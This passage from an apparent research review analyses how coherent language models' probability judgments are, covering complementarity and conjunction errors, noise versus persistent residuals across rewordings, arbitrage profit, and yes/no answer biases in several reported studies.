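The published statistics imply that GPT-5's answers about a given candidate and state varied across personas, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 points. If its answers about Trump and Biden had varied independently by that much, their sum would have missed 100 by about 3 to 9 points on average. The personas might have caused the variation, which would move both answers together. A more likely reason for the match is that the prompt contained the first answer when GPT-5 gave the second, so GPT-5 needed only to subtract it from 100. The six questions about single states came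 first, in one block, and the prompt had room for seven earlier answers.

The sum over four possible results is a better test of shrinkage. Two candidates and two states give four combinations, such as Trump winning both, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Shrinkage would add 2d to the sum, so even a d of 0.05 would raise it to 1.10. GPT-5's average gap was 0.00108, so d is at most about 0.0005. This rules out uniform shrinkage in these answers, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would answer the questions one at a time, because the prompt may have included some of the other combinations.

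Imannezhad and colleagues expected the visible answers to matter little, but did not vary how many there were. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 stock events in one prompt instead of 14 separate prompts, its incoherence almost disappeared, which suggests that visible answers can matter a great deal.

Having earlier answers in the prompt could also explain how GPT-5 satisfied the sums almost perfectly and still committed conjunction fallacies. Its answers about single states dropped out of the prompt as the later questions began, so it could make its recent answers consistent with each other but not with those earlier ones.

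Under the noise model, small random differences between early and late answers can produce the same pattern of single fallacies without double ones when the two probabilities are far apart. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump a probability of about 0.91 of winning Missouri and 0.68 of winning Ohio. If Trump almost certainly wins Missouri whenever he wins Ohio, the probability that he wins both is just below 0.68. An estimate for both that is a few points too high would exceed the earlier answer for Ohio and count as a single fallacy, while a double fallacy would require an estimate above 0.91.

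The strong correlation may follow from complementarity alone. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is false only if Biden wins both. If a model's answers respect this, then

P(A∨B) = 1 − P(¬A∧¬B) and P(A) = 1 − P(¬A)

and P(A∨B) is below P(A) exactly when P(¬A∧¬B) is above P(¬A). Every disjunction fallacy about Trump would then come with a conjunction fallacy about Biden, and the reverse. As the questions covered all four combinations, the two fallacy rates would be identical for every persona. Imannezhad and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5's "or" answers met this condition, but rates of 18.8% and 18.7% and a correlation of 0.97 are close to what it implies. They suggest another explanation themselves, which is that fallacies were too rare for the correlation to mean much.

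GPT-5's training data probably included the result of the 2020 election, which might have made its answers more consistent. To check this, the researchers asked 100 of the personas about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. The fallacy rates were lower still, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

The 78 questions include everything needed to calculate Z1 to Z8, since "Trump wins Ohio and Biden wins Missouri" serves as "A and not B". The study does not report any of these identities, or how much GPT-5's answers varied when the same persona was asked the same question again. It shows that GPT-5 avoided most human errors under these conditions, but it does not test for the inverted U.

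### Other models

Several older models violate complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. People roughly satisfy it when a question states the negation explicitly. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven models on 400 uncertain claims and their negations, though only a subset of 100 for GPT-4o. It averaged five answers to each prompt. Across the seven models, the sum of the two averages differed from 1 by more than 0.10 for 72% of the claims. The rate was lowest for GPT-4o-mini (53%) and highest for Llama 3 (94%).

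Random variation can't plausibly explain this. If the errors were unbiased and normally distributed, a rate of 72% after averaging five answers would require single answers to have a standard deviation of about 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1. Shrinkage toward 0.5 can't explain it either. Freedman and Toni's prompt encouraged shrinkage by telling the models to give moderate probabilities when unsure, but shrinkage should not break complementarity. The models must have favored "yes" or "no", or made errors that differed from claim to claim. The paper reports only the sizes of the gaps, so we can't tell which.

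Freedman and Toni also tested whether models gave a lower probability to a more specific version of each claim. On average, the models did so for 58% of claims. This figure can't be compared directly with human fallacy rates, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and a model that answers in round numbers will often give two similar claims the same probability.

A model that gives incoherent answers might still hold coherent probabilities internally, as people do in both psychological models. To test this, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9b 1,728 questions about dice, along with their complements. The sum of the stated probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. At a temperature of 1, independent noise with a standard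 deviation of about 0.12 per answer would be enough to cause that difference.

The researchers then trained a separate network on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent text. The network was trained to extract from each embedding a single number whose sign reversed when the question changed to its complement. On 480 new questions, the recovered probabilities missed complementarity by 0.04, but the training had imposed complementarity, and without that constraint the gap was 0.35. The recovered probabilities were also slightly less accurate on the new questions than the stated ones, with an average squared error of 0.101 against 0.093. The experiment shows that more coherent probabilities can be built from the embeddings, but not that Gemma uses them when it answers.

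Tests with three or more exclusive outcomes are more informative about shrinkage. The table compares the results of Li and colleagues with those of the election study. Its last column shows the value of d that uniform shrinkage would require, which must be between 0 and 0.5.

| Answers | Outcomes | Sum of probabilities | Required d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated numbers | 3 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
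| Qwen3.8-27B, answer tokens | 3 | 0.71 | impossible |
| GPT-5, some earlier answers visible | 4 | within about 0.001 of 1 | at most 0.0005 |
| People, election questions | 4 | about 1.25 from 1 | impossible |

Jev comes closest to the human pattern in the identities. Its three probabilities added up to more than 1 for 159 of 160 items. Shrinkage with a d of 0.14 also roughly predicts the shortfall in its answers to "or" questions. But it predicts the same shortfall for "not" questions, and Jev's answers to those averaged 0.007 too high. Uniform shrinkage with that d would also keep average answers between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev gave some answers below 0.10 and above 0.90, and its answers to identical questions differed by only 0.012 on average. A human-like sum can therefore come from something other than a uniform pull toward 0.5.

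Zhu and Griffiths took the agreement among their four models as strong evidence that the human pattern is inherent in models trained to predict the next word. The Qwen results count against this, because Qwen is also trained to predict the next word, yet its answer tokens deviate in the opposite direction from people's judgments and its stated numbers add up to almost exactly 1. Later training might hide a tendency that next-word prediction creates, but then we could no longer learn much from the pattern about how current models judge probabilities.

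Potash found a similar lack of agreement among seven models from 2026. The probabilities that each model gave to exclusive possibilities added up to nearly 1, with a median gap of at most 0.02, but most of these checks involved only two possibilities and could not have detected shrinkage. The models erred in different directions on conjunctions. Like people, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give conjunctions higher probabilities than its other answers implied, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them lower ones.

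## Splitting incoherence into random and persistent parts

If a model's answers to related questions conflict, a researcher can repeat the questions to see how much of the conflict is due to chance. The result depends on what the researcher varies between repeats and how they measure the conflict.

### Estimating noise from three wordings

For each item, Potash compared the model's direct probability of an event with the probability calculated from its other answers using the law of total probability. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the calculated probability. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

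For some items, Potash asked every question in three wordings, which gave three residuals. The residual for item i in wording k is

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

where μᵢ is the item's true residual, which an average over many such wordings would approach, and eᵢₖ is noise with an average of zero and variance σ².

Potash first calculates the variance of each item's three residuals and averages these variances over all items, which estimates σ². The next step is to average the three residuals for each item, square that average, and take the mean of the squares. This mean is too large, because an average of three wordings still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3. Potash therefore subtracts that amount:

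**persistent residual = √(mean squared average − σ²/3)**

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistent residual counts as zero.

Suppose one item has residuals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.04, which average to a σ² of 0.025, so the noise, σ, is 0.16. The items' average residuals are 0.3 and −0.1, and the mean of the squared averages is 0.05. Subtracting the part due to noise, 0.025/3, leaves 0.042. The persistent residual is the square root of this, 0.20.

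The subtraction matters a lot when answers are noisy. If a perfectly coherent model had noise of 0.5, its averages over three wordings would still have a typical size of 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. Without the subtraction, that model would seem to have serious persistent incoherence.

The persistent residual combines direction, here the average of the true residuals, with spread, their standard deviation across items:

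persistent² = direction² + spread²

In the example, the direction is 0.10 and the spread is 0.18. A fixed correction could remove only the direction.

### Results for seven models

Each of Potash's items contained a hidden fact that the model had to infer from records. In some items, the model had to infer whether a news source was careful from how often its past reports had been right. In others, it had to infer which of three faults a machine had from an inspection log. A third kind used tables of battery tests, and a fourth used claims from a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Some items gave every probability as a number, while others used only words such as "usually".

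Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts, with every question in a separate session. The noise estimates come from 57 items that Potash asked in all three wordings. Some of these items contain two hidden facts, so the 57 items provide 83 residuals per wording.

The last two columns of the table, which are not Potash's, give the typical (root-mean-square) size of a residual after averaging K wordings, calculated as √(persistent² + noise²/K).

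| Model | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise | Direction | Typical size, 1 wording | Typical size, 25 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | +0.08 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
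| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | +0.14 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 look equally incoherent when tested with a single wording, since both had an average absolute residual of 0.26 over the full set of items. But averaging 25 wordings would remove almost three-quarters of GLM's typical residual and only about half of Gemini's. Adding more wordings would hardly reduce Gemini's residual further, because 0.28 of the remaining 0.30 is persistent.

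With only 83 residuals per wording, these estimates are rough. If noise were normally distributed and each residual independent, a perfectly coherent model with noise of 0.5 would have an estimated persistent residual above 0.16 about one time in twenty. So GLM's 0.11 could be chance, but Gemini's 0.28 almost certainly is not. The two models' intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the difference between the models is uncertain. The projection to 25 wordings assumes that further wordings would vary like the first three.

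A persistent residual can come from a few items, as it did for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its median absolute residual was only 0.013, yet 44% of the variance in its residuals was persistent, the highest share of any model. Most of its answers agreed almost exactly, but a few conflicted widely in every wording. Longer reasoning did not prevent such conflicts. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

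### Is the persistent part a common bias?

For every model except GLM, direction accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, and spread accounts for the rest. Potash concludes that no fixed correction would remove the incoherence and suggests it comes from each model's training rather than from a heuristic that all the models share.

The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second is less certain, because a single rule can produce residuals that differ from item to item. For example, uniform shrinkage toward 0.5 can push the direct answer above or below the calculated value, depending on the item's probabilities. But it is too weak to explain these results, since shrinkage with d = 0.1 gave a residual of only about 0.045 for the textile plant.

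Uneven shrinkage could have a larger effect. One of Potash's claims is true only if all its parts are true. The correct probability of the whole claim is 0.458. One part has a probability of 0.487, and the whole claim has a probability of 0.939 if that part is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model shrinks its uncertain answers with d = 0.1 but correctly answers 0 for the last case. Its direct answer for the whole claim is 0.466, and the value calculated from its other answers is 0.417, a residual of +0.20 in log-odds.

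This kind of shrinkage could explain Claude Haiku 5.5's average residual of +0.22 on claims that came with full numerical information, but not Gemini's average of −0.32 on claims described in words. The models may therefore have different biases, as Potash suggests, but the amount of spread alone does not show this.

### What repeats miss and rewordings catch

The "noise" column includes both repeat noise and rewording noise because Potash asked each wording only once. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how changes to a prompt affect models' accuracy, has the same limitation when it combines the two sources, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit. Separating the two kinds of noise requires several answers to each of several wordings.

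Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected such data for factual and mathematical questions in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on one set, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

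When answers are scored as either right or wrong, the chance that two scores disagree is twice their variance. The wording therefore accounted for about 60% of Qwen's variation within a question, which a researcher who only repeated one prompt would have missed. These results are for the correctness of answers rather than stated probabilities, so the proportion may differ for forecasts.

High agreement between identical repeats is therefore limited evidence of stability. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, using the same input each time. About 96% of the variance lay between survey responses and only 4% between repeats. Three calls were enough to measure what that prompt produced, but repeating the same prompt can't measure how much the forecasts depended on its wording. Some of the 96% also reflects real differences in what the model had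 to forecast.

Comparing rewordings of a question does not reveal the effects of wording they share. Potash's three wordings differed mainly in how the question opened, and every conditional question used the same phrase to introduce the additional information. If that phrase misled a model, the error would count as persistent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for model evaluations in general. Averaging over prompts and repeats reduces the variation they cause, but not the effects of choices that stay fixed, such as the model, the temperature or the scoring method.

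The log-odds scale can also turn random variation into a persistent residual. Suppose the calculated value is always 0.90 and the direct answer is equally likely to be 0.81 or 0.99. The direct answers average 0.90, so the model is coherent on average. But their log-odds average 3.02, while the log-odds of 0.90 is 2.20, which leaves a persistent residual of about 0.83. Potash limited this problem by choosing items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and by moving answers below 0.01 or above 0.99 to those limits. Still, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, were at or beyond the limits.

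### Arbitrage profit and the effect of averaging

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by arbitrage profit, the gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. In the stock example, the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two small ranges and 0.8167 to the wide one that combines them. Suppose a bet on a range pays 1 if the return falls in it and is priced at the model's probability for that range. A bettor who buys a third of a bet on each small range and sells a third of a bet on the wide one takes in 0.0111 more than they spend. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the 0.0111 is certain profit.

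Each test set contained 14 events, formed by combining four ranges for the next day's return. A linear program found the combination of bets with the highest guaranteed profit. A profit of 0.0111 also means that at least one answer must change by 0.0111 or more to make the whole set coherent.

Arbitrage profit tests all the relations among the events at once, so the researcher doesn't have to choose which identity to test. But it is never negative, so random errors in separate sets cannot cancel out in the average. Like an average absolute deviation, the average profit would be above zero even for a model whose judgments are coherent apart from unbiased noise.

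Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the 15 models' average profits ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0027) to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could not explain even GPT-OSS-120B's small average, because the model gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

Andrews and Sarkar tested how much of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was random by averaging up to five of its answers to each question before calculating the profit. The profit fell only modestly. They attribute the small drop to a lack of randomness, since 95% of the answers were identical on all five passes, and conclude that randomness does not seem to be the main source of the model's incoherence.

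Questions with varying answers could have caused many of the average profits of 0.001 or more, even though they make up only 5% of all questions. If they were spread independently across sets of 14 questions, about half the sets would contain at least one. Average profits reached 0.001 in 48 of the 100 sets.

Averaging five answers is also a weak test for rare errors. Suppose the model gives coherent answers of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.7833 on four passes, but on the fifth gives 0.8167 instead of 0.7833 for the wide range. The profit on these three events is zero four times and 0.0111 once, an average of 0.0022. If the researcher averages the answers first, the wide range gets 0.7900, which leaves a gap of 0.0067 and a profit of 0.0022. Averaging has not reduced the profit, even though the error occurred only once.

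Averaging helps only when errors on different passes offset each other, which rarely happens with five passes and infrequent errors. The small improvement is therefore consistent with fixed errors, rare random errors or both. A researcher could distinguish these by checking whether the same answers break coherence on every pass.

The stock example suggests how some errors arise. The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted the days in each range, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, so at least one count was probably wrong. In two other experiments that fit this explanation, the profit fell when Andrews and Sarkar included the correct frequencies in the prompt and rose sharply when they instead told the model to count the returns itself.

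A miscounted day resembles a reading error in the probability theory plus noise model. It could happen by chance on one pass, or on every pass if something about that list regularly causes it. We can't tell how common each case is from the data on the other 14 models, because Andrews and Sarkar asked them each question only once.

### Order violations from sixteen samples

Matta and colleagues tested an inequality instead of an identity. They paired two-step questions, such as which country a certain novel's author was born in, with one-step versions that named the author. They reasoned that a coherent model should be at least as confident in its answer to the easier question. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answered each version 16 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of its most common answer. Confidence was higher for the harder question in 31.0% of cases.

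This count includes every reversal, however small, and a share calculated from 16 answers varies a lot by chance. The table shows how often a coherent model would produce a reversal if its true confidence in the two-step question were 0.80.

| True confidence, easier question | Chance of a reversal with 16 samples each |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% |
| 0.85 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 14% |

Chance alone could therefore produce a rate of 31% if many pairs had similar confidences around 0.8. The rate would be harder to explain by chance if most confidences were close to 1, where ties are common. For example, two true confidences of 0.99 would give a rate of about 13%. The overall rate is not enough to determine how much of it is due to chance.

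Paleka and colleagues allow for chance in their order checks. A pair of forecasts fails only if the two are in the wrong order and the gap between them is large compared with the variation expected from a forecaster who samples a fixed number of times. With 16 samples, confidences near 0.8 and a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations, the gap would have to exceed about 0.36. However, they chose the number of samples themselves and left measuring each forecaster's actual variance to future work.

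The 31% has another problem that more samples would not solve. A coherent model can be more confident on the two-step question than on the easier one if it is wrong about the first step. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the author is Martin, whom it knows was born in France, when the author is really Novak. It should then be at least 90% confident in "France". The easier question names Novak, and the model may have little idea where Novak was born. The two confidences do not contradict each other, because the first depends mostly on where Martin was born and the second on where Novak was born.

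Matta and colleagues argue that the order violations they found are not sampling noise, because using more samples did not reduce them. But they do not report how the number of order violations changed with sample size. Their evidence comes from a different test, which measured how much confidence varied between rewordings of a question. Across six models, this spread rose from 0.438 with 4 samples to 0.508 with 16.

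The spread can rise with sample size even if the model does not change, because the most common answer among n samples always has a share of at least 1/n. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to one wording but a different answer every time to another. With 4 samples, its confidences are 1 and 0.25, a spread of 0.75. With 16 samples, they are 1 and 0.0625, a spread of 0.94.

Small samples distort other measures of variation for a similar reason. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) studied semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's answers are spread over more meanings. The usual estimate was too low at typical sample sizes because small samples miss the rarer answers, so it tends to rise as the sample grows.

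The model's confidence probably does depend on the wording, because the spread across rewordings grew with more samples. If the model were equally confident in every wording, the spread would come from sampling noise and would normally shrink. But the size of the increase is partly an artefact, and the rewording result cannot show that the order violations are persistent. Collecting another 16 answers to each question and checking whether the same pairs reverse again would test that directly.

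### Errors that every repeat shares

Even if averaging removed all incoherence, the answers could still share a large error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies a similar split to errors measured against the truth. The study collected 2.51 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. It measured each error on a logarithmic scale and divided it into the model's average error on that question and a part that varied between answers.

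For the median model, the average error accounted for 0.906 of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for the same kind of task, with 0.70 to 0.95 of the variance shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models, and their questions asked for quantities, so the exact proportions may not apply to probabilities from the strongest current models.

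All 15 of their models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. But this trend explained a median of only 17% of the variation in average error between questions. As in Potash's data, most of the persistent error was specific to each question.

But the balance between noise and persistent error was very different. In all seven of Potash's models, noise made up more than half of the variance of a single-wording residual. This may be partly because a residual measures the difference between a model's own answers. If a mistake shifts the direct answer and the calculated value by equal amounts, it cancels out of the residual but remains in the error against the truth. The persistent part of incoherence can therefore be much smaller than the persistent part of the error.

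Identical answers can also come from a process that makes random errors. In the noise model, a judge who remembers enough days gives almost the same answer every time, because the individual misreadings are random but their total hardly varies. A researcher who repeated the question would measure very little noise and a stable bias.

At a temperature of 0, a language model gives nearly the same answer every time, regardless of any errors that occurred before it chose its words. A stable answer is therefore not evidence against the noise model, and a persistent residual does not show that the language model's underlying probabilities conflict.

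A researcher could test whether uniform shrinkage fully explains the incoherence by averaging the answers over many repeats and wordings, then calculating the coherence identities Z1 to Z8 for each pair of events. Under uniform shrinkage, each identity should deviate by the same amount for every pair. If the averaged deviations differ between pairs by more than the remaining noise, uniform shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

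## Biases tied to question wording and answer format

Repeating a question will not reveal an error caused by its form, but asking about the same event in another form might. Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B this way, asking ten linked questions about each of 160 items.

Jev answers a yes/no question with the probability that a statement is true, and a list of options with a probability for each (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Its developer, TypeSafe AI, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Li and colleagues tested version 1.13. TypeSafe AI has since released version 1.14, which its announcement, *Jev*, describes as improved, so the exact figures may have changed.

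### Ten questions about each item

In 100 of the items, the system read two sentences and judged whether the first made the second definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it read a medical research question and passages from a study without its conclusion, and the labels were "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". Every prompt defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied.

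The researchers asked three yes/no questions about each of the three labels: whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "either Y or Z", the other two labels. A tenth question asked which label applied. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so a coherent system would give them the same probability.

Qwen answered the yes/no questions through two readouts. The answer-token readout covered all nine, while the stated numbers covered only "X" and "not X".

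### The noise floor

Jev's answers to identical questions vary slightly, so even a coherent system with the same variation would sometimes violate complementarity. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. If its answers to "X" and "not X" sum to 1.06 on the first pass and 1.08 on the second, the sums differ by 0.02. The difference between two equally noisy sums has √2 times the standard deviation of either one, so they divide 0.02 by √2 to get 0.014. The average of this quantity over all pairs is the noise floor, which estimates the average absolute deviation that repeat noise alone would cause. The estimate is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed.

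Jev's noise floor was 0.013, and its actual deviation was 0.064. Averaging the two passes reduced the deviation only to 0.063. For Qwen's answer tokens, repeats on 20 items gave a noise floor of 0.006, while the deviation was 0.293.

The table shows how the 480 pairs of "X" and "not X" failed. An answer above 0.5 counts as "yes" and an answer below 0.5 counts as "no".

| Readout | Average absolute deviation | Average signed deviation | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
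|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated numbers | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, answer tokens | 0.293 | −0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions on the same questions, so neither result describes Qwen's bias in general. A researcher who used only one readout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

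The noise floor measures only how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. Li and colleagues used one wording for each form of question and had no control for rewording that keeps the meaning the same. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its probabilities for X and "not X" missed summing to 1. Some of that deviation may therefore come from sensitivity to wording in general rather than difficulty with negation specifically.

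### Averages that need no correct answers

Exactly one of an item's three labels applies, so coherent probabilities for the labels sum to 1 and average 1/3, and those for their complements average 2/3. Li and colleagues could therefore measure the average error of each form of question without knowing the correct answers.

The last column of the table gives the departures that uniform shrinkage toward 0.5 would produce with d = 0.14. These values are not from their paper.

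| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, stated numbers | Qwen, answer tokens | Shrinkage, d = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 1/3 | +0.047 | +0.009 | −0.095 | +0.047 |
| "Not X" | 2/3 | +0.007 | +0.046 | −0.169 | −0.047 |
| "Y or Z" | 2/3 | −0.043 | not asked | −0.232 | −0.047 |

The departures show where each violation of complementarity comes from. Jev's signed deviation of +0.054 is mostly an excess on "X". The same excess occurs in each of its three single-label answers, which is why they sum to 1.14. Qwen's stated numbers have the same signed deviation, but almost all of it comes from "not X".

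The figure for Qwen's stated answers to "X" is near zero because two opposite errors cancel. The answers averaged 0.030 too low on the sentence pairs and 0.072 too high on the medical questions. The three labels therefore summed to about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for the medical questions, although the overall sum is close to 1.

### How well shrinkage fits Jev

Li and colleagues do not fit a shrinkage model. Under such a model, Jev's sum of 1.14 implies a d of 0.14. The average answer is then too high by d/3, or 0.047, when the coherent average is 1/3, and too low by the same amount when it is 2/3.

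The model matches the result for "X" automatically, because that number was used to choose d. The only other match is "Y or Z", where the observed value is −0.043 (95% interval −0.050 to −0.037). The model fails on "not X", where Jev's average was slightly too high rather than too low.

Changing the curve would not explain why Jev's average answers for "not X" and "Y or Z" differ by 0.050. Any model in which the average answer depends only on the event's probability predicts the same average for both, because they have the same probability.

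The probability theory plus noise model allows a higher error rate for some kinds of question. On the medical items, separate error rates fit the answers, with a d of about 0.15 for "X", 0.13 for "Y or Z" and 0.09 for "not X". But on the sentence pairs, answers to "not X" averaged 0.029 too high. No error rate produces this, because shrinkage toward 0.5 can only lower an average that should be 2/3.

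Combining a lean toward "yes" with weaker shrinkage, by adding 0.027 to every answer and setting d to 0.06, reproduces Jev's averages for both "X" and "not X". But "Y or Z" would then average 0.007 too high instead of 0.043 too low, so "or" questions would need a separate correction. Three adjustments could fit any three averages, so we cannot tell from these averages how much of Jev's error is shrinkage.

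Jev's individual answers are harder to reconcile with a d of 0.14, because they ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. Reading errors can push a single answer below 0.14, the lowest possible average, by chance. But Jev's repeat noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so an answer of 0.01 would be roughly twelve standard deviations below that average.

Jev's lean toward "yes" was also stronger when its answers were less certain. When its answer to "X" was between 0.3 and 0.7, the answers to "X" and "not X" summed to 1.13 on average. When the answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, they summed to 1.01. Uniform shrinkage predicts a sum of 1 in both ranges. Part of the drop occurs because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less near 0 or 1. But the average absolute deviation also fell in log-odds, from 0.64 to 0.24, so Jev's confident answers were in fact more coherent.

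### Yes/no questions and lists of options

When Jev chose among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always summed to 1. They differed from its yes/no answers about the same labels by 0.091 on average. Dividing the three yes/no answers by their sum did not reduce the average difference, which was then 0.096. The format therefore affects how Jev divides probability among the labels, as well as what the probabilities add up to.

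Sending all ten questions in one request changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a question did (0.0116 on average, compared with 0.0118). For GPT-OSS-120B, putting related questions in one prompt had removed almost all the incoherence. Willison reports that Jev evaluates questions in parallel, which would explain the contrast, because no answer could then depend on another.

### Qwen's lean toward "no"

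All three forms averaged too low in Qwen's answer-token readout. Symmetric shrinkage cannot explain this, because it would raise the average for "X". Pushing answers away from 0.5 would lower the average for "X" but raise the other two. Any rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike gives answers that sum to 1 for an event and its opposite. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.74, so the readout must be biased toward "no".

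A lopsided prior could create such a lean. The average answers for "X" and "not X" lie on the line 0.78θ − 0.02, and a judge who added imaginary instances only against the event would produce nearly the same line. But this line implies that the two averages sum to less than 1 by the same amount for every label, whereas the shortfall ranged from 0.038 for "negative" to 0.472 for "entailment". For "entailment", Qwen's answers averaged 0.11 on the plain question and 0.42 on the negated one.

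The word "not" isn't the main cause either, since "Y or Z" averaged even lower. But on about 30% of those questions, "yes" and "no" together had less than 80% of the token probability, which makes the readout less reliable. When Li and colleagues excluded these questions, the average absolute deviation between "X" and "Y or Z" fell from 0.343 to 0.278, still far above Jev's 0.054.

Jev and Qwen ranked the likelihood of labels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between their answers to "X", but the sizes of their violations correlated at only 0.18. If some items were confusing in themselves, both systems should have failed on the same ones more often.

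### Do most models lean the same way?

Among other models, some lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "must", including whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. They turned off reasoning where they could. They measured a model's lean as its accuracy when the right answer was "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer was "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would score +1.

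Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The direction varied even within one family. Among the Qwen3 models, the lean was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.17 at 32 billion. A correction estimated on one model could therefore worsen the judgments of another model in the same family.

The way a question expressed negation also affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 said "yes" to 10% of questions that asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 66% of those that asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid", even though the right answers were the same. Hasan and colleagues suggest that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Li and colleagues had avoided "Is the label not X?" for a similar reason.

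An earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), reported that models generally lean toward "no" in English. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. GPT-4o chose the second option in 1,265 of 3,394 cases. When asked whether the first option was right, it said "no" in 2,145. The other four models also shifted toward "no", but Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

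Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, partly because most also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed. But answering "no" to that question means accepting the first option. GPT-4o had originally chosen that option 2,129 times, yet it said "no" to the disagreement question only 1,476 times. All five models show this drop, which fits a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains better than it fits a preference for the word "no". A habit of picking the first of two listed options could also have inflated the original counts.

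### Remarks that should not matter

The wording around a question can affect coherence even when the question does not change. In the stock experiment, Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short note between the past returns and the question. They tried seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, all with GPT-OSS-120B.

Most of the notes raised the arbitrage profit. The largest increases came from a note that gave the requester's gut feeling as a probability of around 70% and from one that expressed optimism. Remarks about the requester's phone battery being at 70% and about having had coffee also raised it. Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant context could increase incoherence tenfold.

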